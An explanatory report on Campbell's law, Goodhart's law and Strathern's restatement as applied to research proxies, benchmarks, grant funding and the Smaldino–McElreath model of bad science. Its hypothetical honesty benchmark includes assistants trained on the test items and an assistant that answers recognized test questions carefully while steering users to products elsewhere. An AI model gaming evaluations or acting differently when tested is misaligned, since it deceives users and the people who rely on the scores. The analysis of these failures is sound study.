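# Campbell's Law, Goodhart's Law and Strathern's Restatement Applied to Research Aims

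## Research aims, proxies and what it means to optimize one

Campbell's law, Goodhart's law and Strathern's restatement are closely related warnings that a number tends to become a worse guide once people base decisions on it. The psychologist Donald Campbell, the economist Charles Goodhart and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern each observed this in a different setting between the 1970s and the 1990s. The most quoted version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers have since applied the idea to school tests, hospital statistics and AI systems that learn by raising a score. It also applies to research, where scientists, mathematicians and engineers judge one another by papers, citations, solved problems and scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), none of which is the purpose of the research.

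### Why a research community needs proxies

A research aim is what a research community wants to achieve, such as understanding a subject, curing a disease or making AI systems safe. A proxy is something observable that stands in for the aim when people choose or judge work. For example, a mathematics department may want to hire the person who will add most to the understanding of geometry over the next thirty years, but its hiring committee has to judge candidates now, using a list of papers and some letters as proxies.

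John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, trace the need for proxies to three limits that any decision-maker faces. First, many goals cannot be observed directly. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi wanted fewer rats but could not practically keep a continuous count of them, so it paid residents for each dead rat and later for each tail. Some residents began breeding rats. Understanding is much harder to measure than a rat population. Second, foresight is limited, and a perfect proxy for the value of a piece of research would have to account for everything that will ever follow from it. Third, decision-makers have to choose. A funder with four hundred applications and money for ten must rank them, and a consistent ranking implies a single scale, however many considerations go into it.

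Braganza, one of the same authors, had already made the case for science in particular in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022). Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate, meaning whether another laboratory that repeats it will get the same result, but they have to decide whether to accept it before anyone knows. A university that then hires on the publication record also lacks that information. Reviewers are few, so each verdict rests on a small sample of opinion. Braganza concludes that competitive systems often cannot do without proxies, which is the reason to study how they go wrong.

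The difficulty is most acute in grant funding, because reviewers have to judge the work before it exists. In the essay *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner describes how "excellence" comes to mean features that an applicant can display in advance: planned deliverables, formal completeness and a story about impact. Funding then shifts away from exploratory projects and towards those whose course the applicant can specify with confidence. This is a practitioner's observation, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible because an honest exploratory proposal can promise few specific deliverables.

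A research aim can be vague as well as distant or hidden, and mathematicians argued publicly about theirs in 2026. On September 11, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration against AI companies' use of famous open problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026) published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories hold that the primary goal is conceptual understanding, and that solving problems is a tool and a proxy for it. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, takes the same view and adds a practical reason. People who lack understanding cannot work out which question they need answered, so they cannot simply order answers from mathematicians and skip the explanations.

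Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), but granted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. What counts as understanding has changed before. Geometric construction gave way to symbolic calculation, and later came computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, an argument spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen does not think it is necessarily a defect if a whole group of mathematicians must work to interpret what an AI system produces. Both sides therefore agree that the aim is understanding, but this agreement does not settle how much an AI-generated proof is worth.

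Braganza treats this looseness as normal and takes the goal of a competitive system such as science to be whatever people agree it should achieve. People often make that agreement more precise by pointing out where the proxy has failed. Complaints about studies that fail to replicate, for instance, help clarify what people had meant by "good research". Stating a rough goal is better than stating none, because without a goal we can't tell whether a proxy has diverged from it.

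### Measures, targets and optimization pressure

Suppose a research field wants AI assistants that do not mislead users. Its aim, V, is that people who rely on an assistant come away with true beliefs. Nobody can check this across millions of private conversations, so the field adopts a proxy, U, which is an assistant's score on a fixed, public set of 500 questions with an answer key. Before the field adopted U, a few researchers tested the assistants then available, which scored between 200 and 350, and watched them work with real users. The assistants with higher scores misled people less. A hundred teams now compete for the top score, and the leading teams get the grants, conference talks and jobs.

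When the researchers ran that first trial, the score was a measure, a quantity they used to learn how things stood. Once grants depend on it, it becomes a target, a measure that people try to raise or are rewarded for raising. The questions and the scoring rule haven't changed, but a hundred teams now have a reason to care about the number itself. The entry on Goodhart's law on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a more everyday case. A university promotes people by how many papers they publish, so a researcher with one good paper splits it into three incomplete ones.

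Optimization pressure is how strongly choices favour high values of the proxy. A buyer who picks the higher-scoring of two assistants applies less pressure than a funder who backs the highest-scoring of a hundred. If each of the hundred teams has privately tried fifty variants and submitted only its best, the winner is the best of 5,000, although the public ranking lists only a hundred. The stakes also matter. John and colleagues note that many commentators expect a proxy to diverge further from its goal when more depends on it. On their account, the pressure does harm only if there are also ways to raise the proxy that are at least partly independent of the goal. They hypothesize that more complex systems offer more such ways, but say this still needs rigorous testing.

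People can apply this pressure by selection or by intervention. Selection means choosing among existing options by their proxy value, without changing the options or their scores, as a hospital does when it installs the top scorer among the hundred finished assistants. Intervention means acting to change the proxy value itself, as a team does when it retrains its assistant until the score goes up. The distinction matters because an intervention can break the connection that made the score informative. In a research community, selection and intervention reinforce each other, because funders select among teams, and the teams, who know how funders select, intervene on their own scores.

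### Four ways a proxy can fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed a classification of these failures in "Goodhart Taxonomy", a post on the forum LessWrong dated December 30, 2017. David Manheim then helped to turn it into a paper, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. They use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms. In the field with the 500 questions the four would look roughly like this:

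- Regressional failure: the winner of the hundred owes part of its lead to luck with these particular questions, so it misleads users more often than its score suggests.
- Extremal failure: assistants that score above 450, far outside the range the researchers checked, get there by hedging every answer until no sentence is false and users come away with the wrong idea anyway.
- Causal failure: a team trains its assistant on the 500 questions and their answers, and the score rises while the assistant's conduct on every other question stays the same.
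- Adversarial failure: a company that mainly wants to sell things, and knows that buyers consult the ranking, builds an assistant that recognizes the test questions, answers those with care, and steers users towards the company's products the rest of the time.

MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives Garrabrant's examples from basketball, where height correlates with ability. A random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who was only 6'3" (regressional). The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Someone who practices basketball to get taller will be disappointed (causal), and aspiring professionals might lie about their height (adversarial).

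The mechanisms often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge, and not everyone accepts that they belong under one name. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that regressional failure has little to do with the original law. If a score was an imperfect guide from the start, and higher scores still go with better assistants across the whole range, then making the score a target has not made it a worse measure. The objection seems right about the wording of the law, but it matters less for a community deciding what to believe about its winners, because anyone who takes the top score at face value will overrate the winner whatever the error is called. The post also notes an unevenness in the categories that is harder to dismiss. The regressional and extremal categories are based on statistics, while the adversarial one is based on agents and what they want.

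### From one decision-maker to a community

Manheim and Garrabrant build their formal account around a single actor, whom they call the regulator. A system can be in any of a set of states s, and the regulator's goal assigns each state a value V(s). (They write G for the goal and M for the proxy.) The regulator lacks the knowledge to act on V(s) and sees only the proxy U(s), so the regulator sets a threshold c and admits the states for which

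U(s) ≥ c.

Raising c increases the optimization pressure. If each state is an assistant, c is a pass mark on the 500 questions. Everything in the account follows from one party setting that mark and wanting one definite thing.

A research community has no such party. In the fictional field, no one sets c. The effective pass mark depends on what several funders, a few dozen reviewers and the hiring committees of many universities find impressive that year. They would not all write down the same V either, as the argument among the mathematicians shows. John and colleagues raise the same doubt about academia and markets, where the goal may be a social agreement that keeps shifting, and they think proxy failure does not require a well-defined regulator. Their table of examples still divides science neatly, with funders and universities as the regulator and researchers and laboratories as the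 regulated parties. Actual researchers are on both sides, since someone who submits an assistant to the ranking in March may sit on a grant panel in June.

This matters because the boundary between two of the failures depends on who counts as the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' test scores, which does not improve learning. They class this as a causal failure if the teacher is the regulator, but as a different case if the teacher is an agent whom someone else regulates. Similarly, a team that adds the 500 questions to its training data could be committing either kind of failure. If the team sincerely wants honest assistants and believes that practice on the questions will produce them, the failure is causal, and someone can explain the mistake to the team. If the team wants the grant and knows how the funder chooses, the failure is adversarial,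 and explaining will not help. The training data and the resulting score could be identical in both cases.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) considers several agents, each with its own goal and metric, and lists the ways they can spoil one another's results. In "accidental steering", several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, which can happen even when their goals agree. Manheim went further in a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, arguing that every multi-agent failure reduces to a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If that is right, the same mechanisms apply to a research community, and the remaining task is to find out who or what triggers each one. But Manheim was mainly concerned with interacting AI systems, and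 the model assumes that every agent has a definite goal, which is a strong assumption for a field that disagrees about what understanding is.

It is unclear which of the four failures occur when a hundred teams and their funders raise a proxy for an aim they share only loosely, and which require a single decision-maker. Regressional failure seems most likely to occur with many teams, since it needs only a noisy score and people who pick winners by it. It is less certain that the causal and adversarial categories apply, because telling them apart requires knowing what the people involved were trying to do.

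## What Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern each claimed

Campbell was concerned with police officers, teachers and soldiers who want a number to look good because they will be judged by it. Goodhart was concerned with central banks that try to steer an economy using a relationship found in past data, and Strathern with universities where an exam result had changed from a description of a student into an expectation. The familiar one-line version of their claims covers all three cases but leaves out who has to do what before the measure fails, and we need to know that before applying it to a research community.

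### Campbell's two laws

Campbell's law comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a paper on evaluation research, then a young field that studied whether social programmes achieved what governments intended. Campbell spends much of the paper defending experiments against colleagues who preferred qualitative observation. Near the end, he discusses statistics such as the unemployment rate and the cost-of-living index, which had become a regular part of political decisions in the United States. He compares them to votes, which people try to tamper with because votes decide who gets jobs, money and power. He expected people to tamper with statistics too once similar things depended on them.

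He then states two "pessimistic laws" that he says hold "at least for the U.S. scene". He says that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Writers now quote both laws as a single sentence, but either can hold without the other. Campbell cites research on an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, so the office did its job worse even if its count of placements was accurate.

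Campbell's best evidence that the indicator itself gets corrupted is a comparison of voting and census figures in Chicago. Elaborate precautions protected the vote, while the census had only a few, easily evaded ones. Yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census, although it missed many young Black men, and Campbell thought they were right. His explanation was that votes had always had real consequences, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. For decades politicians had even neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each census. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, because public trust is not the same as accuracy and votes differ from censuses in other ways. But unlike most of his examples, it includes an indicator that nobody had much reason to corrupt.

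Both kinds of corruption occurred together in policing. Some jurisdictions judged their police by the "clearance rate", the proportion of crimes solved. Campbell takes the details from a 1966 study by Skolnick. Officers could raise the rate by not recording citizens' complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime, and this was hard to check because no independent record of the complaints existed. They could also raise it through plea bargaining, in which the prosecutor and court agree on a punishment with a defendant who pleads guilty. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by also confessing to unsolved burglaries, so those who confessed to the most crimes could receive the most lenient treatment. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

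Campbell also draws on a large literature about Soviet industry. The monetary value, weight and number of goods had been useful summaries of a factory's output before planners made them official goals. Factories with a goal for value kept making a single product to avoid stopping to retool. Nail factories made their largest nails when the goal was weight and their smallest when it was number. In Vietnam, the US military introduced the "body count" as a reform, because earlier estimates of enemy casualties were unverifiable and implausibly large. The new figure included only bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then used it to judge individual battalions, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside or instead of gaining territory. Campbell also blames this pressure for Lieutenant Calley's part in the massacre at My Lai, which is a strong claim about the effect of one statistic.

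Campbell calls his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". He picked cases that had gone wrong and did not count the indicators that governments had used without trouble, though he mentions that a few, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant. His examples establish that this sort of corruption happens and show how people do it. They give much less support to the claim that corruption grows steadily with use, since hardly any compares light and heavy use of an indicator.

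### The teaching contract in Texarkana

One of Campbell's cases comes from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where outside contractors gave extra teaching in schools to children who had fallen behind. The contractors used teaching machines and individualized lessons, and their contract tied their pay to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. The contractors had a philosophical defence for this.

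An achievement test works because it is a sample. Suppose a child should be able to answer a thousand arithmetic questions, and the test contains fifty of them. If nobody has prepared for those fifty, a child who gets 25 right can probably answer about half of the thousand. If a contractor has drilled the child on the fifty, a perfect score gives no information about the other 950, and the child has missed some lessons because of the drilling. Campbell makes both points, and adds that such tests may be valuable under normal teaching that aims at general competence.

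The contractors replied that they had done what they had agreed to do, because the agreement defined the goal as improving scores on that one test. Their reply relies on operational definition, the doctrine that a concept means no more than the procedure that measures it. In the notation of the previous section, they claimed that V and U were the same thing. If they were right, nothing had failed, and they had met the goal very efficiently.

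Most people thought the Texarkana case was a scandal. Earlier in the paper, Campbell observes that meters in physics laboratories often malfunction, and that scientists usually discover this through ordinary qualitative knowledge, together with assumptions about what the meter should show. If the reading defined the quantity, no meter could ever be wrong. He therefore recommends that when the people involved in a programme judge it differently from the statistics, evaluators should treat the statistics as suspect until they understand why. The same reasoning applies to Texarkana, because anyone who objects that the children hadn't learned arithmetic must have some idea of what learning arithmetic means apart from the test.

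The contractors' defence is harder to dismiss if a goal is whatever people agree on, as Braganza holds, because they were appealing to an agreement. But the contract only settled what would earn a payment. The reaction to it is decent evidence that parents, schools and evaluators had agreed on something else, even if nobody had written it down. A research team that tops a benchmark by training on its questions could offer the same defence, which would sound more convincing the less the field had said about the benchmark's purpose.

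Campbell reports that people were still debating whether contractors could tutor pupils on similar items from other tests, a much less obvious abuse. He also passes on rumours of cleverer tricks elsewhere in compensatory education. Some programmes apparently gave the initial test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. Others taught only the pupils with the lowest initial scores, some of whom had just had a bad day and would have done better the second time without any teaching.

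### Goodhart and the money supply

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he coined his law for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, the law first appeared in one of his two papers, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was referring to a relationship between money and income.

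Central banks wanted low inflation but had no way to set it directly. In the early 1970s they increasingly adopted an intermediate target, the quantity of money, which they hoped they could manage. There are several ways to count money. A narrow aggregate includes little more than cash and current accounts, and broader ones add various savings deposits. Under any definition,

quantity of money × velocity = nominal income,

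where nominal income is the country's total income in current prices, and velocity is the ratio that makes the equation true. The equation becomes useful only if velocity is stable. Suppose a country has £20 billion of money and a nominal income of £60 billion, so that velocity is 3. If velocity stays at 3 and the central bank lets money grow by 6 percent, nominal income will also grow by 6 percent. If the country produces 2 percent more goods that year, about 4 percent is left for price increases. So a central bank that trusts the relationship can choose a growth rate for money and expect roughly the inflation it wants.

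In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a republication of the Sydney paper, describes the experience of operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

The encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (Goodhart, 2025) explains that each country naturally chose to target the monetary aggregate that had until then shown the most stable relationship with nominal income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some deterioration was unsurprising after the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust of 1973–74. But the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the very aggregates that the authorities had targeted, which general turmoil doesn't easily explain. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said that the bank had not left its monetary targets, "rather they left us."

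The usual explanation is that people found substitutes. Suppose the central bank in the invented country above limits growth in the kinds of deposit it counts. Banks and their customers still want to lend and borrow, so they move business into accounts that fall just outside the definition. Counted money grows by 6 percent to £21.2 billion, as planned. But people are now also spending from accounts that the bank doesn't count, so velocity rises from 3 to 3.3, and nominal income rises by nearly 17 percent to almost £70 billion. The central bank has hit its target but lost control of inflation, even though it counted the money correctly.

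An aggregate chosen as a target could also become less reliable through luck, without anyone reacting to the choice. Suppose a central bank compares four equally reliable aggregates. Over the past ten years, purely by luck, forecasts from them have missed nominal income by an average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent. The bank picks the aggregate with the 1 percent error. Over the next ten years the luck evens out and all four miss by about 2.5 percent, so the chosen aggregate has deteriorated the most. Luck of this kind can't explain why the chosen aggregate would end up worse than those the bank passed over, which we would expect if people were reacting to the target. Goodhart's brief description fits either pattern.

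Goodhart has never claimed that the evidence was strong. The entry describes the law as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview for Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart said the law was better known than perhaps hundreds of his more serious articles. But Goodhart did later use the law in serious work. Goodhart (2006) considers whether it helps to explain the experience of the European Central Bank, and Goodhart's LSE publication list includes a 2023 article with Christopher Hennessy on the law and machine learning.

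### The Lucas critique

In 1976 another economist, Robert Lucas, provided the deeper analysis that Goodhart had not attempted. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that a statistical relationship partly reflects how people behaved under the policy of the time, so economists can't use it to predict what will happen under a different policy. For example, suppose firms have hired more workers in years when prices rose unexpectedly. If a government tried to create jobs by raising prices every year, workers and firms would come to expect the rise and build it into wages, and the extra hiring would stop.

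Under Lucas's argument, economists can still try to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and work out from that how people would behave under the new policy. Goodhart's law is more pessimistic because it includes no such advice.

Goodhart thinks that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is somewhat more general, because it covers the authorities as well as the people they regulate. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or decline to act when they notice someone manipulating the figures. This matters for research because a funding agency that has promised more highly cited papers has little reason to ask where the citations came from.

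### Strathern's restatement

Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular wording twenty-two years after the Sydney conference, in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an article about British universities. Writing as an anthropologist, she comments on the "audit explosion", the spread of procedures for evaluating performance. National bodies had begun to scrutinize universities' teaching, research and administration. Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, a writer on accounting and accountability, and smoothed his wording. In a 1996 book chapter, Hoskin had turned Goodhart's law into the claim that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

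Strathern's example is the 2.1, or upper second, the second-highest class of British undergraduate degree. She argues that the more a 2.1 is expected of students, the less it helps to tell them apart. An employer who requires a 2.1 excludes two-thirds of students if a third of them get one, but only a tenth if nine in ten do.

In this example, the class of degree can become less useful to employers without anyone cheating or making a mistake. More students may get a 2.1 because examiners have become lenient, but also because students work harder or lecturers teach better. In the last two cases, the target has succeeded. Universities use degree classes both to encourage learning and to rank students, and if every student learned enough to get the same class, the ranking would be worthless. Similarly, a research benchmark no longer separates methods if they all get nearly full marks, even if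 all of them really are better than before.

Strathern then follows Hoskin into history. Targets that seem measurable are attractive tools for improvement, because people can equate getting better with a rising number. Hoskin saw in this a confusion of "is" and "ought", since the same mark describes how a student has done and sets a standard for how students should do. Together with written, numerically marked exams, it led in his view to the modern idea of accountability, which people in Britain first put into words around 1800. Universities were therefore among the inventors of the practice that auditors later applied to them. (Psychologists and accounting researchers have since studied a related habit, surrogation, in which people come to treat a measure as the thing it was meant to represent.)

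Goodhart's encyclopedia entry treats Strathern's version as a restatement of the same concept, but Mari (2018), writing on the theory of measurement, lists the two as separate formulations. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, also distinguishes them, and thinks that a great deal was lost when "statistical regularity" became "measure". A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. Davies reads Goodhart's law as being about policies that rely on a proxy for the hidden internal state of a complex system, and he takes the lesson to be that you should target what you care about. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he notes that Goodhart can hardly have opposed targets in general, since he advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting.

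Davies is right about Goodhart, but his advice doesn't protect anyone from Campbell's law. In his smallpox example, a government that wants to eliminate the disease can target the number of infections, since that is what it cares about. But the government sees only the number that local officials report. If those officials expect to lose their jobs over a bad figure, they can leave cases out, as the police left out complaints.

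Strathern's sentence also omits Campbell's claim about corruption of the process being measured. Someone who knows only that sentence may conclude that the worst outcome of a bad target is a useless number, when in Texarkana the children also lost lessons. In the abstract of her article, Strathern does warn that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

### Who came first

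Campbell has a good claim to priority over Goodhart. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference. Jeffery Rodamar of the US Department of Education argued in 2018 that Campbell's formulations go back to 1969. Goodhart mentions only monetary data in his account of his law's origin, so there is no reason to suspect that he borrowed from Campbell.

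Neither was the first to notice the problem. Campbell cites a 1956 essay by V. F. Ridgway on the dysfunctional consequences of performance measures. Jerome Ravetz's book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971) is closer to this report's subject. Ravetz pointed out that when a task's goals are complex or subtle, the skilled people who carry it out can pursue their own goals at its expense. That describes scientific work fairly well, although Ravetz did not formulate a law about measures.

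### Which failures the three laws describe

Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their four categories do not match the original discussions, because nobody had laid out the older laws formally. They do place Campbell's law, which they treat as a form of adversarial failure, and they give it a small model. Let the regulator's proxy be

U = V + X,

where V is the aim and X is error. An agent has a different aim, W, and knows that the regulator will choose by U. The agent therefore favours options for which the product W × X is large.

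Suppose that W and X are independent and that X averages zero. The covariance between W and W × X equals the average of X times the variance of W, so at first it is zero. The agent's criterion, W × X, looks useless even for the agent, because it is large both when W and X are high and when both are very negative. Then the regulator keeps only the options with U above some threshold. High values of U tend to come with high values of X, so among the remaining options the average of X is positive, and so is the covariance. The regulator has removed most of the options that were bad for the agent. For instance, a company might enter a competition with only those products that are profitable and that the scoring rule overrates. The judges would then tend to pick profitable products without knowing anything about profits.

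Few of Campbell's cases resemble this mechanism. The Texarkana contractors wanted high scores because the contract paid for them, not because the test happened to serve some hidden project. Manheim and Garrabrant call this situation the "cobra effect", after a story about colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The regulator uses an incentive to make the agent want a high U, and the agent finds some cause of U that the regulator had overlooked. In Texarkana, that cause was familiarity with particular questions. The police and the nail factories fit this description too. The cobra effect is still a form of adversarial failure, so the general placement stands, but it fits most of Campbell's cases better than the model that bears his name.

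His examples also support the complaint that the adversarial category is different in kind from the other three, because it describes why someone causes a failure, while they describe how the proxy diverges from the aim. The programmes that admitted only the lowest scorers were exploiting chance error, which is the source of regressional failure. The contractors raised scores in a way that didn't depend on learning, which is how causal failure works. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this overlap when they write that agents can produce effects of any of the other three types.

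Garrabrant considers adversarial failure the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's law too, which seems less convincing for the monetary case. A depositor who moves savings into a better-paying account may never have heard of the monetary target, and is not trying to use it for any purpose. Bankers presumably knew more, and "adversarial" fits them to the extent that they designed accounts to escape the controls. But the relationship would break whether or not anyone meant to evade them. The law's wording, "pressure" for "control purposes", refers to an intervention by the authorities, and under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions a collapse caused by the regulator's own action is a causal failure. The original episode may include other kinds too. Choosing the aggregate with the best record can lead to regressional failure, and the oil shock moved economies well outside the range in which anyone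 had observed the relationship, as in extremal failure. Goodhart had too few observations to separate these kinds of failure.

Strathern's example does not fit the scheme easily. If examiners have relaxed their standards, the failure is causal. If students have really improved, then U and V have risen together and none of the four failures has occurred, although the measure no longer serves one of its purposes.

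The three laws also differ in how much central control they assume. Goodhart's involves a central bank with one target and the means to pursue it. Campbell's requires only that people use an indicator for decisions, and the voters and party officials in his Chicago example had no common regulator. Strathern's requires still less, since an expectation can spread among students, employers and universities without anyone deciding on it. Her version therefore applies most easily to a research community, but it is also the least specific about what will go wrong.

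### Objections to the classification

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional failure lies outside the original law and tries to define what should count. One candidate definition is that attempts to achieve V by optimizing an imperfect proxy U will often fail. This would include regressional failure, but also nearly every disappointment. The post favors a narrower definition, under which the attempt must fail by more than the proxy's imperfection would lead us to expect. This excludes ordinary regressional failure, because it is that expected error.

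The post mentions a complication and sets it aside. When we look only at high scorers, the correlation between the proxy and the aim usually falls. Suppose that U and V are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and that selection shrinks the variance of U to a fraction k of what it was. The correlation among those selected is

ρ√k / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²k).

If ρ is 0.7 and we keep the top tenth of candidates by U, then k is about 0.17 and the correlation drops to about 0.37, without anyone changing their behavior. The line that predicts V from U stays the same, so a higher score still predicts a better candidate on average, by the same amount as before. The correlation drops because the scores are less spread out, while the error around the line is as large as before.

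So the objection is correct for Goodhart's law, since the regularity survives, and for Campbell's, since there is no corruption. It is weaker for Strathern's version. She complained that the 2.1 no longer distinguished between individuals. Similarly, once a committee has shortlisted the top tenth of applicants by score, the score becomes a poor guide to choosing among them.

The complaint that "adversarial" is too broad is stronger. *Some Comments* suggests several ways to divide the category. An incentive can reward the wrong outcome, or it can be right overall but wrong in places, like a tax rule that makes it costly to earn slightly more than some threshold. Separately, agents may have so much influence over the reports that deceiving the principal is easier than doing the work. The author offers these divisions tentatively, and Manheim replied that the paper had acknowledged that the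 adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work.

Campbell's two laws contain a distinction that is more useful for research. Some people corrupt the indicator, like the police officers who did not record complaints, and others distort the work but report it truthfully, like the employment office that chose easy cases. An auditor could have found some of the complaints missing from the police files by asking residents which crimes they had reported. A similar check on the employment office might have found that every placement was genuine. In the same way, one laboratory may fabricate data and another may give up hard problems for publishable ones, but checking the data will expose only the fabrication.

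## How a research community optimizes a proxy without a central optimizer

A research community can put strong pressure on a proxy even if nobody has decided to maximize it. Suppose psychology departments pay close attention to how many papers a job candidate has published. Laboratories that publish a lot will place more of their students in jobs, and those students will keep using the methods they learned there. This is selection, and it works even if nobody in the laboratory cares about the count. Other researchers notice what departments reward and respond to that incentive by picking projects that yield papers quickly. Still others internalize the proxy. They come to believe that good science consists of a long publication list, and would keep adding to theirs even if departments stopped counting.

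These channels call for different remedies. A course in statistics can correct a misunderstanding, but if the people who apply what it teaches publish less and lose out on jobs, selection will undo the effect. A department can remove the incentive by no longer counting papers, but researchers who have internalized the count may still pursue it.

### Selection among laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a computer model of the selection channel. They start from Darwin's conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect who reproduces, and offspring inherit them. Research methods meet these conditions. Laboratories use different methods, methods that yield papers help people get jobs, and students learn their methods from supervisors and successful role models. Competition for jobs is also intense. Evolutionary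 biologists hired by the French research organization CNRS in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, compared with 22 for those hired in 2013.

The model contains 100 laboratories. Each has three properties, which describe its whole way of working and not only its statistics:

- Power, W, is the probability that the laboratory gets a positive result when the hypothesis it tests is true.
- Effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives.
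- The replication rate is the share of its studies that repeat published work.

Every time step begins with a round of research. A laboratory starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e,

so careful laboratories start fewer studies. One in ten new hypotheses is true. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W, and a false one with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

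All laboratories begin with W = 0.8 and e = 75, so α is 0.8/16, or 5 percent. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

After the research, the program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten again and copies the one that has gained most from its publications to create a new laboratory. In the copy, each property that can evolve has a 1 percent chance of shifting by a small random amount. The new laboratory therefore inherits a method, and whether that method spreads depends on the publication record.

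Smaldino and McElreath first let power evolve while holding effort fixed. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 100 percent, so laboratories "confirmed" every hypothesis they tested. This result is unrealistic because nobody would trust such a laboratory, and institutions can check some aspects of power. Smaldino and McElreath then held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve. Effort fell, and the share of published findings that were false rose.

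The equations show why. Over 100 time steps without replication, a single laboratory would on average produce the following:

| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5 | 3 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 6 | 14 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8 | 60 | 88% |

A laboratory that works at effort 15 publishes 20 papers in the time a careful one publishes 8, so it is more likely to found new laboratories. It also publishes slightly more true findings, because it runs more studies and its power is no lower. The harm in this model is that readers can't tell the 6 true findings from the 14 false ones. Someone who only counted discoveries would think the field was improving. This result depends on the assumption that carelessness doesn't reduce power, which Smaldino and McElreath defend as a simplification. If careless studies also missed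 real effects, the harm would be greater.

No one in the model cheats, and no laboratory changes its method in response to a reward. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to giraffes, whose necks grew longer because long-necked animals left more offspring, not because any giraffe stretched. In a real laboratory, a student might learn a quick style of analysis from a productive supervisor, sincerely believe it is sound, and get a job partly because of it. Common statistical misunderstandings among psychologists tend to make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that hurt careers are much rarer. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would wishful thinking.

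### Replication, speed and the historical record

Smaldino and McElreath expected readers to object that replication would catch careless laboratories, so they set conditions in their model that favored it. Journals published every replication, and each was worth half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing it. Effort still collapsed, and forcing half of all studies to be replications only delayed the collapse.

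This happens because a new laboratory copies the most successful of ten laboratories, not the average one. In a simpler simulation without evolution, half the laboratories worked at effort 75 and half at effort 15. With enough replication, the high-effort laboratories earned more on average, but some low-effort laboratories escaped detection by luck and earned the highest totals.

Other researchers later rewrote the program from its published description, and Smaldino and McElreath joined them only afterwards, to discuss the results. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reproduced four of the five figures and traced the discrepancy in the fifth to a coding error in the original program, which ignored changes in the replication rate when that rate could evolve. In the corrected program, laboratories turned almost entirely to replication,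 because a replication could be published whatever it found. They abandoned it once effort had fallen so far that new "findings" were easy to get. The false-positive rate ended at 67 percent, the value the formula gives for the minimum effort of 1. The original conclusion still held, but the replications that spread were careless, and selection for them helped to reduce effort. A funder that rewarded replications by number might therefore get many bad ones.

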